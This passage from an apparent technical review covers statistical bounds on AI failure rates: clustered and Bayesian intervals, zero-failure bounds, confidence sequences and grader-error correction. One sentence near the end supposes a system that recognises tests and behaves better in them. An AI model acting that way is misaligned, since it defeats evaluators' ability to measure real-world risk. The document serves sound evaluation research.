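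The clustered experiments used 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of five questions, or 10 to 300 questions in total. The 20-cluster setting has the same layout as the developer's 20 items with five runs each. The number of successes per cluster followed the beta-binomial model of the previous section. The Bayesian method used the same model, with a uniform prior on the average rate and a Gamma(1, 1) prior on d, a parameter that controls how similar the clusters are. The program fits the model by drawing 10,000 pairs of the average rate and d from the prior, weighting each pair by its likelihood and resampling the pairs in proportion to their weights.

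Only this clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage at all four sizes. Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap gave coverage that was too low in small samples, as did methods that ignored the clusters. Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available frequentist method for such data. The comparison omits two natural competitors, the adjusted Wilson interval and the beta-binomial profile interval.

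The results were similar for comparisons of two models and for estimates of F1 scores. Coverage stayed close to the nominal level for Bayesian intervals but fell below it for bootstrap intervals in small samples.

### Good average coverage was guaranteed

In the main experiments, the simulation and the Bayesian method used the same prior and model, so the method's correct average coverage mostly confirms that the program works. Suppose someone draws a true rate from a prior, generates data from it, and calculates a 95% credible interval with the same prior and model. For any given data set, the true rate lies in the interval with probability 95%, by the definition of the posterior. The average over all data sets is then also 95%, whatever the sample size. The Wilson method's good result is more informative than the Bayesian one because the Wilson method uses no prior.

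Averaging over a uniform prior also gives little weight to low failure rates, since only about one in 100 simulated rates is below 1%. The normal interval, for example, averages 92.5% coverage but has only 63% coverage at a true failure rate of 1%. At the same rate, the uniform-prior Bayesian interval has 92.1% coverage. When it misses, it always lies entirely above 1%, so it overstates the failure rate.

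Bowyer and colleagues address this with further simulations. They kept the uniform prior in the analysis but drew the true success rates from distributions centred near 17%, 50% and 83%. With independent questions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this excess width shrank quickly as the samples grew. The results were similar when they fixed the success rate at 50%, 80% or 95%, with 3,000 data sets for each rate. In the simulations with clustered questions and mismatched priors, the clustered Bayesian intervals remained close to ideal.

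These checks answer the objection for moderate rates. None of the fixed success rates exceeds 95%, so none tests a failure rate below 5%. The ablations changed only the distribution of the average rate. Even with a fixed average, every clustered data set used a new d drawn from the Gamma(1, 1) distribution that the Bayesian method assumed.

In this model the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + d), so the prior on d implies a prior on ρ, with a median of 0.59 and 95% of draws above 0.25. The developer's estimated correlation of 0.48 is well inside that range. A correlation of 0.034, the median between repositories on SWE-bench Verified, would almost never occur under this prior. The simulations therefore don't show how the method performs when clustering is weak, or when the correlation is always high instead of high on average.

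### Hierarchical models

The clustered model is a simple hierarchical model in which each item has its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution that the analysis also estimates. This avoids the problem with separate uniform priors. With the maximum-likelihood values from the previous section (an average rate of 6.1% and ρ = 0.41), an item with no failures in five runs has an expected rate of 1.4%, instead of 14.3% under its own uniform prior. The worst item has an expected rate of 63%, compared with its observed 80%.

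In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), Corani, Benavoli and colleagues applied a hierarchical model to pairs of classifiers tested on many data sets. They report that analysing all the data sets together gave a lower estimation error than averaging the results on each data set separately. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of a Google model for tutoring, uses hierarchical regressions because each participant and each expert judged the same systems several times. HiBayES, AISI's framework for evaluation statistics by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, also uses hierarchical Bayesian models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which uses Bayesian methods to decide when to end an evaluation, cites HiBayES.

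Many hierarchical models give item i log odds of failure μ + uᵢ, where uᵢ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. An evaluator who converts μ back to a probability gets the failure rate for a typical item, which can be far below the population rate, the average over all items. With μ = −4 and τ = 2, the typical item fails in 1.8% of runs, but the average is 6.8%. If a safety threshold is set for the population rate, the evaluator needs to compare it with the average.

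### The prior on variation between items

With few items, the prior on the correlation (or on τ) can matter more than the prior on the average rate. The following table uses the beta-binomial model with a uniform prior on the average rate and varies only the assumption about ρ.

| Assumption about ρ | 95% upper bound, 6 failures | Probability that the rate is below 10%, 6 failures | 95% upper bound, no failures |
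|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 11.4% | 0.89 | 2.9% |
| Fixed at 0.11 | 10.6% | 0.93 | 3.6% |
| Uniform prior from 0 to 1 | 18% | 0.67 | 9% |
| Prior used by Bowyer and colleagues | 18% | 0.65 | 9% |
| Fixed at 1 | Impossible | | 13.3% |

With six failures, the two broad priors agree, and both give slightly higher upper bounds than the adjusted Wilson method's 17.4%. Their agreement is reassuring but limited, since both allow for strong correlation. An evaluator who was sure that ρ is 0.11, perhaps because of earlier systems, would get a bound of 10.6%. (This is even lower than the bound for independent runs, because a model with weak correlation attributes the repeated failures mostly to the worst item and fits an average rate of only about 4.4%.)

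When the test produces no failures, its data can't correct a bad assumption about ρ, and the upper bound ranges from 2.9% to 13.3%. A developer who reports 3.6% relies on the earlier systems as much as on the new test.

There is little evidence on the coverage of hierarchical models with few clusters. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues include designs with two and six clusters, but only with a matching prior for d. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the software package evalstats, uses a frequentist framework even though one of the intervals it recommends favours Bayesian methods. One of its stated limitations is that its intervals for repeated runs have not been validated.

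Until such evidence exists, evaluators can test a hierarchical model by simulating their own evaluation design. The developer would set the true rate at 10%, repeatedly simulate 20 items with five runs each at several correlations, and count how often the posterior upper bound falls below 10% at each correlation.

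## Bounds when no failure is observed

If all 100 of the developer's runs pass, the normal formula and the bootstrap both give a failure rate of exactly zero. The likelihood method gives an upper bound of 1.3%, but its bounds fall below the true rate too often. The exact binomial method still works, and with no failures it reduces to a formula that evaluators can check by hand.

### The rule of three

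If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at level 1 − α is the rate at which this probability has dropped to α:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = α.
2. Take the nth root, which gives 1 − p = α^(1/n).
3. The bound is therefore 1 − α^(1/n).

These bounds come from the confidence distribution C(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of runs. For 100 runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound is 3.0%, and the confidence that the rate is below 10% is more than 0.9999.

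The exact bound, 1 − α^(1/n), equals 1 − exp(ln α / n), which is slightly less than −ln α / n when n is large. For α = 0.05, −ln α is 2.996, so the 95% bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). The numerator is 2.3 for a 90% bound, 4.6 for a 99% bound and 3.7 for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. The approximation is conservative because it is higher than the exact bound. With 20 runs, it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 13.9%.

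Every system that passes all n runs gets the same bound, whether its true failure rate is 2% or one in a billion. The bound isn't an estimate of that rate, and a smaller bound may only mean that the evaluators did more runs.

### What a clean benchmark can rule out

A clean result is reassuring only if an unsafe system would probably have failed at least once. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates the chance of a clean result for test suites of different sizes, treating the prompts as independent:

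| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A system that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all of them 59.4% of the time. It would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73.1% of the time. The largest suite in the comparison is a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, and the system would pass every question in it about one time in eight.

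Runs with no failures on AdvBench and on this version of SafetyBench give 95% upper bounds on the failure rate of 0.57% and 0.14%, respectively. These bounds are valid if the prompts are independent, but they may be too weak for a widely used system. At a rate of 0.57%, 100,000 similar requests would produce about 570 failures.

The paper also covers how far a clean result should shift belief between two candidate rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A tenfold ratio takes 458 prompts in the first comparison and 4,602 in the second. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate once the higher one is below about 0.0014%. That limit is partly due to comparing a rate with its half, because distinguishing the same rate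 from one near zero would take about half as many prompts.

### Twenty clean items with five runs each

The 3.0% bound requires independent runs. When the target is the population rate, runs on the same item are correlated, which makes evaluations with no failures more common. An item with failure rate q passes five independent runs with probability (1 − q)⁵. This function is convex, so its average over items with different rates is higher than its value at their average rate. A population with a few bad items therefore produces evaluations with no failures more often than a population with the same average rate but no variation between items.

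The developer can get a valid bound without knowing the correlation by counting the 20 items instead of the 100 runs:

1. Let S be the share of an item's five runs that fail, and let A be 1 if any of them fails and 0 otherwise. S can never be larger than A.
2. The average of S over the population is the failure rate p. The average of A is the chance π that a randomly drawn item fails at least once. Hence p ≤ π.
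3. The items are independent draws, so all 20 are clean with probability (1 − π)²⁰, which is at most (1 − p)²⁰.
4. If p were above 13.9%, this probability would be below 5%. So 13.9% is a valid 95% upper bound.

The bound requires no assumption about how runs on the same item depend on each other, so it holds even if they are exact copies. It can't be lowered without a further assumption, because if every item either always fails or never fails, S equals A and the repeated runs add no information.

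Under this bound, the confidence that the rate is below 10% is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.878, so the developer can't release the system. The developer would need 29 items with no failures, but one run on each would be enough. The items must still be independent. If the 20 items came from five templates, the same argument would apply to the templates and give a bound of 45%.

The beta-binomial model gives values between 3.0% and 13.9%. At ρ = 0.5, the chance that an item passes all five runs simplifies to

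(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)(1 − p/4)(1 − p/5).

Raising this probability to the 20th power and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives a bound of 6.4%. The design-effect shortcut divides the 100 runs by 3 and uses 33.3 in the exact formula, giving 8.6%. The shortcut's bound is higher because the design effect matches the variance of the failure count, whereas the bound depends on the probability of no failures. At low rates, five correlated runs are as likely to reveal a failure as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3, independent runs, but the design effect counts them as only 1.7.

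| Assumed ρ | Beta-binomial | Least favourable item rates | Design-effect shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The third column does not assume that item failure rates follow a beta distribution. It uses the distribution that makes observing no failures most likely for the given p and ρ, in which some items share one failure rate and the others never fail. The shortcut's bound is at least as high as this worst-case bound throughout the table, so the shortcut is cautious for this design if the assumed ρ is right.

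### Clean data can't supply the correlation

The correlation ρ describes whether failures occur together, so neither the analysis of variance nor the likelihood can estimate it from an evaluation with no failures. Under the reporting template in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, evaluators either estimate ρ from the run or state an upper bound for it. After a run with no failures, they can only state the bound, and they have to get it from a source other than that run.

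Suppose the 100 clean runs come from a system that was patched after failing six times. The evaluators could reuse the earlier correlation estimate of 0.48, which gives a beta-binomial upper bound of 6.2%. But the 95% interval for that correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.83, and a value of 0.83 raises the bound to 10.4%. The patch may also have changed the correlation. If it fixed the item with four failures, any remaining failures may be scattered over many items or concentrated on a type of request that the test set doesn't include.

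The release decision therefore depends on ρ, which can't be checked against the new data. The developer can release the system if ρ is below about 0.8 under the beta-binomial model, or below about 0.69 with the least favourable item rates. Correlations that high do occur, with a median of 0.74 on the LeetCode problems. The developer should report 13.9% as the bound that the data support, and give any lower bound with the assumed ρ and its source.

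### Items that pass five times and fail later

If an item passes all five of its runs, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 45%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 runs of the same item without a failure. An item that fails in 2% of runs passes all five 90% of the time.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) measured how many such items a short evaluation misses. The study ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each on two small open-weight models, then 150 times each in a separate evaluation.

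| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate with 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The average failure rate hardly changed, because five runs per prompt already estimate it without bias, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A developer who wants to find and fix dangerous prompts therefore can't assume that a prompt with no observed failures is safe. The 13.9% bound also covers only the average failure rate. The share of items that could ever fail might still be 100%. If every item failed in 0.1% of runs, there would be a 90% chance that 100 runs all passed.

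Extra runs find more hidden failures when evaluators choose prompts that are likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-run results and features of the prompt text, and used it to rank the clean prompts. The top tenth contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's. Ranking prompts by similarity to those that had already failed worked nearly as well for Qwen.

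The counts of hidden failures are reliable only if the automated judge is very accurate. In a check of 200 responses, the judge agreed with a human on 80%. With 150 runs per prompt, if the judge wrongly flagged just one safe response in about 3,900, that would be enough to explain all of Gemma's hidden failures, and a check of 200 responses couldn't detect an error rate that low. Some of the 214 prompts may therefore be safe.

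### Reliability arguments for dependent tests

Software engineers have long faced the same problem with control systems that must pass thousands of tests without a failure. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) list several reasons why one failure makes the next more likely. A failure may corrupt internal data that the tester doesn't reset, or it may be a sign that the computer is overloaded. The inputs to control software also change gradually, so once they enter a region where the program fails, the next few are likely to be there too.

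They warn that positive correlation between tests makes estimates of the failure probability per run too optimistic. But if failures in operation come in bursts, assuming independence understates the chance of completing a mission without any failure. When both kinds of correlation are present, the predicted chance can be too high or too low.

The proposed solution is to redefine the run so that successive runs are independent in operation. For a spacecraft, one run could be a whole mission phase instead of one cycle of the control program. For software that fails in bursts, testers can count the start of each burst. Counting 20 items instead of 100 runs follows the same principle.

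Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, object that independence always remains an assumption, however carefully testers define a run. They use a model in which each result depends on the one before. The failure rate is x, and a failure follows another failure with probability λ. The chance of n clean runs is then

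(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ = x, the runs are independent and this probability equals (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ = 1, every run repeats the first result, so the probability is 1 − x for any n. With a failure rate of 10%, the probability of 100 clean runs is about 0.003% under independence, 30% at λ = 0.9 and 90% at λ = 1. This dependence can also extend across items, in which case even the 13.9% bound would no longer hold.

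The assessor gives a prior distribution for the failure rate and a probability that the tests are positively correlated, but doesn't have to say how strongly. Salako and Zhao find the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with those statements could give. In their examples the target is a failure probability of at most one in 10,000, as for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant. With a 5% prior probability of positive correlation, this lowest confidence in the target first rises with the number of failure-free tests, but eventually falls towards zero. A prior probability of negative correlation makes almost no difference.

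A simplified calculation shows why confidence falls. Suppose an assessor considers three kinds of system:

- Good systems have a prior probability of 75%. They fail once in 100,000 independent demands.
- Bad systems with independent failures have a prior probability of 20%. They fail slightly more than once in 10,000 demands.
- Bad systems with perfectly correlated results have a prior probability of 5%. Their failure rate is the same, but if they pass the first test they pass every test.

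Tests without a failure soon rule out bad systems whose failures are independent, so confidence that the target is met rises from 0.75 to about 0.90 after 36,000 tests. But even a good system will probably fail at least once in several hundred thousand tests, whereas a bad system whose failures are perfectly correlated almost certainly won't. Confidence therefore falls to 0.09 after 500,000 tests without a failure.

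The decline depends on the prior giving no weight to systems that never fail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also considers a nuclear protection system simple enough to have no faults. If the prior probability of perfection is θ and that of positive correlation is φ, confidence in a target b approaches θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ). With θ = 0.70 and φ = 0.05 the limit is 0.93, so no number of clean tests would raise confidence to 0.95.

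The same paper finds that a few failures can eventually give more confidence than no failures. An isolated failure followed by many passes rules out perfect correlation, so further passes count as evidence. The profile likelihood similarly gave a lower upper bound after one failure than after none.

A faulty grader that never detects failures would make the first result repeat forever, and so would tests that are all too easy, even though few assessors would believe literally in a system that behaves this way. Salako and Zhao mention both possibilities, and more tests of the same kind can't rule out either. When testers understand the dependence between results, Strigini and Littlewood's redefinition of the run is the better way to handle it. The conservative calculation is more useful for showing how much of the stated confidence depends on that understanding, and when the remaining budget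 should go to checking the grader and the test cases.

### Lower bounds from output probabilities

Confirming a very low target failure rate takes an impractical number of failure-free tests, even if the tests are independent. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 conclusion that nobody can confirm ultra-high dependability of software numerically. Evaluators with access to a language model's internals have an extra source of information, because they can read the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) instead of just sampling responses.

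*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a model's token probabilities to bound the chance that it gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of reaching a branch is the product of the token probabilities along the way. The algorithm follows the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When a classifier labels a partial response harmful, the algorithm adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring it. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because the branches don't overlap and the search may have missed others.

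Unlike a 95% confidence bound, this lower bound is certain if the classifier's verdicts define what counts as harm and a harmful partial response remains harmful whatever follows. Given these conditions, the token probabilities make a large sample unnecessary. In practice, a classifier's verdicts may not match real harm. In three of the experiments, the classifier only searched for certain words, so it would also count a response as harmful if it mentioned one of them in a warning.

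In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed each method to generate 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, giving a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0% to 5.2%. At the same settings, the tree search gave a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, an evaluator would need to sample over two million responses on average to see one failure.

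The method can therefore prove that a risk exists even when sampling finds no failures, but it can't show that the risk is small. An upper bound would require the evaluators to account for nearly all the probability in the tree, and an output that begins harmlessly can still become harmful. The true rate could be anywhere between 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ and the 5.2% upper bound from sampling. The lower bound also applies only to one prompt at one temperature; at a temperature of 0.2, it was 3.76 × 10⁻¹⁹.

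### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer usually cares more about prompts it hasn't tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be among many more than the evaluators can try. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Evaluators can estimate this by repeated sampling, or calculate it directly if they are looking for one specific output. The forecast has four steps:

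1. Convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), which rises with q.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n to predict the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴. The line through these two points implies that the logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third for every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. An evaluation with one response to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no failures.

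Jones and colleagues made forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts and tested them against results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For specific outputs about making dangerous chemical and biological substances, the predicted worst-case probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. In a smaller test, they sampled responses repeatedly and counted any response containing a key term as a success. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

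The method replaces a larger sample with two assumptions. The tested prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts the system will receive, and the pattern among the ten riskiest prompts must continue far beyond the data. If a rare type of prompt works by a different mechanism and none appears in the test set, the fitted line can't account for it. The forecasts are single numbers without uncertainty estimates, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work. A forecast that is too low a third of the time can't serve as a 95% upper bound. Such a forecast is more useful for deciding, after an evaluation with no failures, whether to test more prompts before release.

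## Adaptive testing, changing conditions and imperfect graders

Most bounds in the previous sections assume that evaluators fix the numbers of items and runs in advance, that the system and the test conditions stay the same, and that the grader scores every run correctly. A developer who tests more prompts because an evaluation found no failures violates the first assumption. Correcting for clusters doesn't help when any of these assumptions fails.

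### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose runs are independent and two teams test the same system. Team A plans exactly 40 runs and sees one failure. Team B tests until the first failure, which comes on run 40.

| | Team A, 40 runs planned | Team B, testing until the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 40p(1 − p)³⁹ | p(1 − p)³⁹ |
| C_upper(p) | 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰ − 40p(1 − p)³⁹ | 1 − (1 − p)³⁹ |
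| 95% upper bound | 11.3% | 7.4% |
| Confidence that the rate is below 10% | 0.920 | 0.984 |

The likelihoods differ only by a constant factor, so the deviance and a Bayesian analysis with the same prior each give both teams the same bound. The exact bounds differ because they depend on the probability of all results at least as favourable as the observed one. For Team A, those results are zero or one failure in 40 runs. For Team B, they are all sequences in which the first 39 runs pass.

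Each bound has at least 95% coverage under its own plan, but the teams can't swap them. If Team A reported 7.4% after one failure, its bounds would be too low in 16% of evaluations of a system with a true rate of 8%. Some statisticians dislike that coverage depends on results that never occurred, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the plan.

### Checking the bound after every run

Evaluators often have no stopping plan. Suppose a developer calculates the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound after every run and releases the system as soon as the bound drops below 10%. The earliest possible release is after 29 runs with no failures, 46 with one, 61 with two, 76 with three or 89 with four.

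A system with a true rate of exactly 10% has less than a 5% chance of meeting any given one of these conditions. Its chance of meeting at least one of them within 100 runs is 11.5%, compared with 2.4% if the developer checks only once, at run 100. The series of bounds therefore has 88.5% coverage over those 100 runs, and the system will eventually pass if the developer keeps testing indefinitely.

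Medical statisticians have known about this problem since at least the 1960s. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, point out that companies still make the same mistake when they monitor online experiments. Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have at least a 95% probability of all containing the true value. They prove that this is equivalent to 95% coverage at every possible stopping time, so evaluators can stop for any reason, including a favourable result.

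### How betting produces a confidence sequence

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct confidence sequences from imaginary bets. To test a candidate failure rate m, the evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets on each run. Let Xᵢ be 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes. After t runs, the evaluator's wealth is

M_t(m) = ∏ᵢ₌₁ᵗ [1 + λᵢ(Xᵢ − m)].

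The bet λᵢ is positive if the evaluator bets on a failure and negative for a pass. It may depend on earlier results but not on run i, and it must be small enough that wealth can't become negative. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. If the true rate is m, then Xᵢ − m averages zero given the past, so no betting strategy makes money on average. A process with this property is a martingale.
2. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.
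3. The evaluator plays this game for every candidate rate at once and rules out a rate when its wealth reaches 20. The chance of ever ruling out the true rate is therefore at most 5%.

For a confidence level of 1 − α, the evaluator replaces 20 with 1/α. If the bets don't depend on the level, the resulting sets are nested and form a conservative confidence distribution that stays valid at any stopping time.

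Suppose the developer tests m = 10% by betting as if the true rate were 5%. Each pass multiplies wealth by 0.95/0.90, or 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or one half. Wealth first reaches 20 after 56 runs with no failures, 70 runs with one, 84 with two or 97 with three. Six failures in 100 runs leave 2.5 units, so the developer can't rule out 10%.

A system with a true rate of 10% now passes within 100 runs in 1.5% of evaluations, and in at most 5% even if testing continues forever. A system with a true rate of 5% passes within 100 runs in 31% of evaluations, compared with 43.6% for a single Clopper-Pearson check at run 100. But the developer may keep testing after run 100, and a system with a 5% rate passes after about 180 runs on average.

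The fixed bet tends to lose wealth when a system's true rate is 8%, so the system may never pass. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid this by adjusting each bet to the results so far. The guarantee holds for any betting strategy, but a better strategy gives narrower intervals.

### The constant-rate assumption and the cost in width

The betting method assumes that the chance of failure, given all earlier results, is the same for every run. The runs need not be independent in any other sense. But if the target is the population rate, repeated runs on one item violate this assumption. In the running example, the chance of failure rises from 6% to an estimated 60% after a first failure on the same item.

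Evaluators can fix this by betting once per item, using the share of its runs that fail. This works because the method accepts any value between 0 and 1, and the expected share for each newly drawn item is the population failure rate. With 20 items and no failures, the largest allowed bet gives an upper bound of 13.9%, the same as the distribution-free bound in the previous section. With the developer's six failures, even the best constant bet, chosen with hindsight, gives an upper bound of about 22%. The adjusted Wilson bound was lower, at 17.4%, but lacks the betting method's guarantee.

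Howard and colleagues find that the extra width is moderate when evaluators choose the method well. One of their confidence sequences is at most twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample interval over sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude. Simpler formulas can give much wider intervals. For pass or fail outcomes, their best-known closed formula gives an interval of about ±20 percentage points after 100 runs, because it allows for the largest possible variance. They don't recommend it in practice unless a simple formula is essential.

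*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) presents confidence sequences whose width depends on the variance of the data. They rely on a large-sample approximation, so they are a poor choice when there are few failures.

### Adaptive choice of items

Confidence sequences are beginning to appear in language-model evaluation. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses historical data to predict a new model's results and choose the next benchmark question. It designs the selection method together with the confidence sequence, so the interval for the model's average benchmark score remains valid whenever testing stops.

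The validity comes from that joint design. *Knowing When to Stop* instead describes a method that stops testing when an estimate is precise enough, and warns that adaptive item selection may invalidate the decision to stop. Stopping early also leaves out the hard questions if a benchmark lists the easy ones first. The evaluation framework Inspect can shuffle the items, but doesn't by default. For rare failures, stopping at a given precision also favours low estimates, because an interval for a failure rate is narrowest when no run has failed.

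### Picking the best of several systems

Testing several versions of a system, like checking one system repeatedly, gives a developer several chances to pass. Suppose a developer writes ten system prompts, all with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each in 100 independent runs. Each version has a 2.4% chance of passing the Clopper-Pearson rule, but the chance that at least one passes is 21%. Using a 99.5% bound for each version would keep that chance at or below 5%. The developer could also pick the best version and test it again on new items.

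Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study this problem for automatic prompt tuning, in which a program searches for the instructions that give the highest benchmark score. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has ended:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates and set aside items that the search did not use.
2. Split these items at random. Use the candidates' scores on one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets.
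3. Apply the weights to the scores on the other part, and average the results over ten splits.
4. Calculate an interval with a bootstrap that reweights items and accounts for their effect on both the weights and the final scores.

In simulations, nominal 95% intervals had coverage between 93.7% and 96.0% when better candidates received gradually more weight. When only the top scorer in each split was selected, coverage fell to 89.8% for candidates of nearly equal quality. The bootstrap works poorly in this case because a small change in the data can abruptly change which candidate wins.

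Zhang and colleagues also tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The winner's score on the evaluation items was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Much of this gap arises because the reference value is for a rule that chooses which candidate to deploy at random. At the setting used, a candidate with ten points higher accuracy is only about 11% more likely to be chosen. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with how its own deployment rule performed on fresh data, the average errors were nearly equal, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

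The experiments therefore show that a report should state the rule for choosing the deployed system, but not that SIREN is more accurate for a developer who will deploy the top scorer. SIREN's guarantee also treats the shortlist as fixed, so it excludes the uncertainty from running the search again.

### Which average survives a change in conditions

The betting method needs a constant failure rate, but some confidence sequences don't. Those of Howard and colleagues cover the average chance of failure over all runs so far, where each run's chance is conditional on everything that happened before it. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give a formula for a confidence sequence that covers the same average and adapts to the variance. These methods remain valid when conditions change, but the average they cover may not be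 the one the developer needs.

| Change | Average that is still covered | Rate that is not covered |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the system during testing | Average over all versions, weighted by their number of runs | Rate of the final version |
| Testers choose prompts for difficulty | Average over the prompts they tried | Average over users' prompts |
| The system behaves differently in use | Rate under test conditions | Rate in use |
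| Earlier runs influence later ones | Average of the rates given earlier runs | Rate of a run that starts fresh |

Suppose a patch halfway through 100 runs lowers the failure rate from 10% to 2%. A confidence bound computed from all 100 runs applies to the average rate, 6%, which isn't the rate of either version. To bound the rate of the patched version, the developer can use only the 50 runs after the patch. If those runs are independent and all pass, the 95% upper bound is 5.8%.

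Choosing difficult prompts usually raises the observed failure rate, and reusing the results that led to the choice exaggerates the increase. In the running example, the three items that failed at least once did so in six of their 15 runs, or 40%. The fitted beta-binomial model predicts only about 32% for fresh runs on these items, because some of the observed failures were bad luck. If testers choose prompts at random with known, unequal probabilities, they can weight the results to estimate the population rate, but not if they stop testing prompts that seem safe.

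A test can bound the failure rate in real use only under an assumption about how closely real use resembles the test. Suppose at least 95% of real use resembles the test and nothing is known about the rest. If the upper bound on the failure rate for use that resembles the test is 3.0%, the overall rate could be as high as 0.95 × 3.0% + 5%, or 7.85%. More testing reduces the 3.0% but not the 5%. If a system recognises tests and behaves better in them, its real use might not resemble the test at all, and the evaluation would then give no upper bound for real use.

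Runs can also influence each other, as when agents in AISI's cybersecurity runs used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. As an extreme case, suppose the first of 100 runs fails with probability 10% and the other 99 copy its result. The average failure rate that a confidence sequence covers is then 0.1% if the first run passes, because all later runs have a failure rate of zero, and 99.1% if it fails. The sequence can cover either average correctly, but neither is close to 10%. To estimate the failure rate for a fresh start, evaluators need several groups of runs with no contact between groups, and should treat each group as one cluster. If all the runs had contact, the evaluation has only one cluster.

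### Correcting a failure rate for grader error

Even with a perfect sampling plan, evaluators observe the grader's verdicts and not the failures themselves. Let f be the grader's false-positive rate, the chance that it flags a safe run, and let g be its false-negative rate, the chance that it misses a failure. The expected share of flagged runs, q, has two parts:

1. Real failures that the grader catches contribute p(1 − g).
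2. Safe runs that the grader wrongly flags contribute (1 − p)f.
3. Adding them gives q = f + p(1 − f − g), and solving for the failure rate gives p = (q − f)/(1 − f − g).

Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the grader flags 2% of safe runs and misses 10% of failures. It then flags 2.88% of all runs, and 69% of the flagged runs are safe. The formula recovers the 1%, but only because f and g are known exactly.

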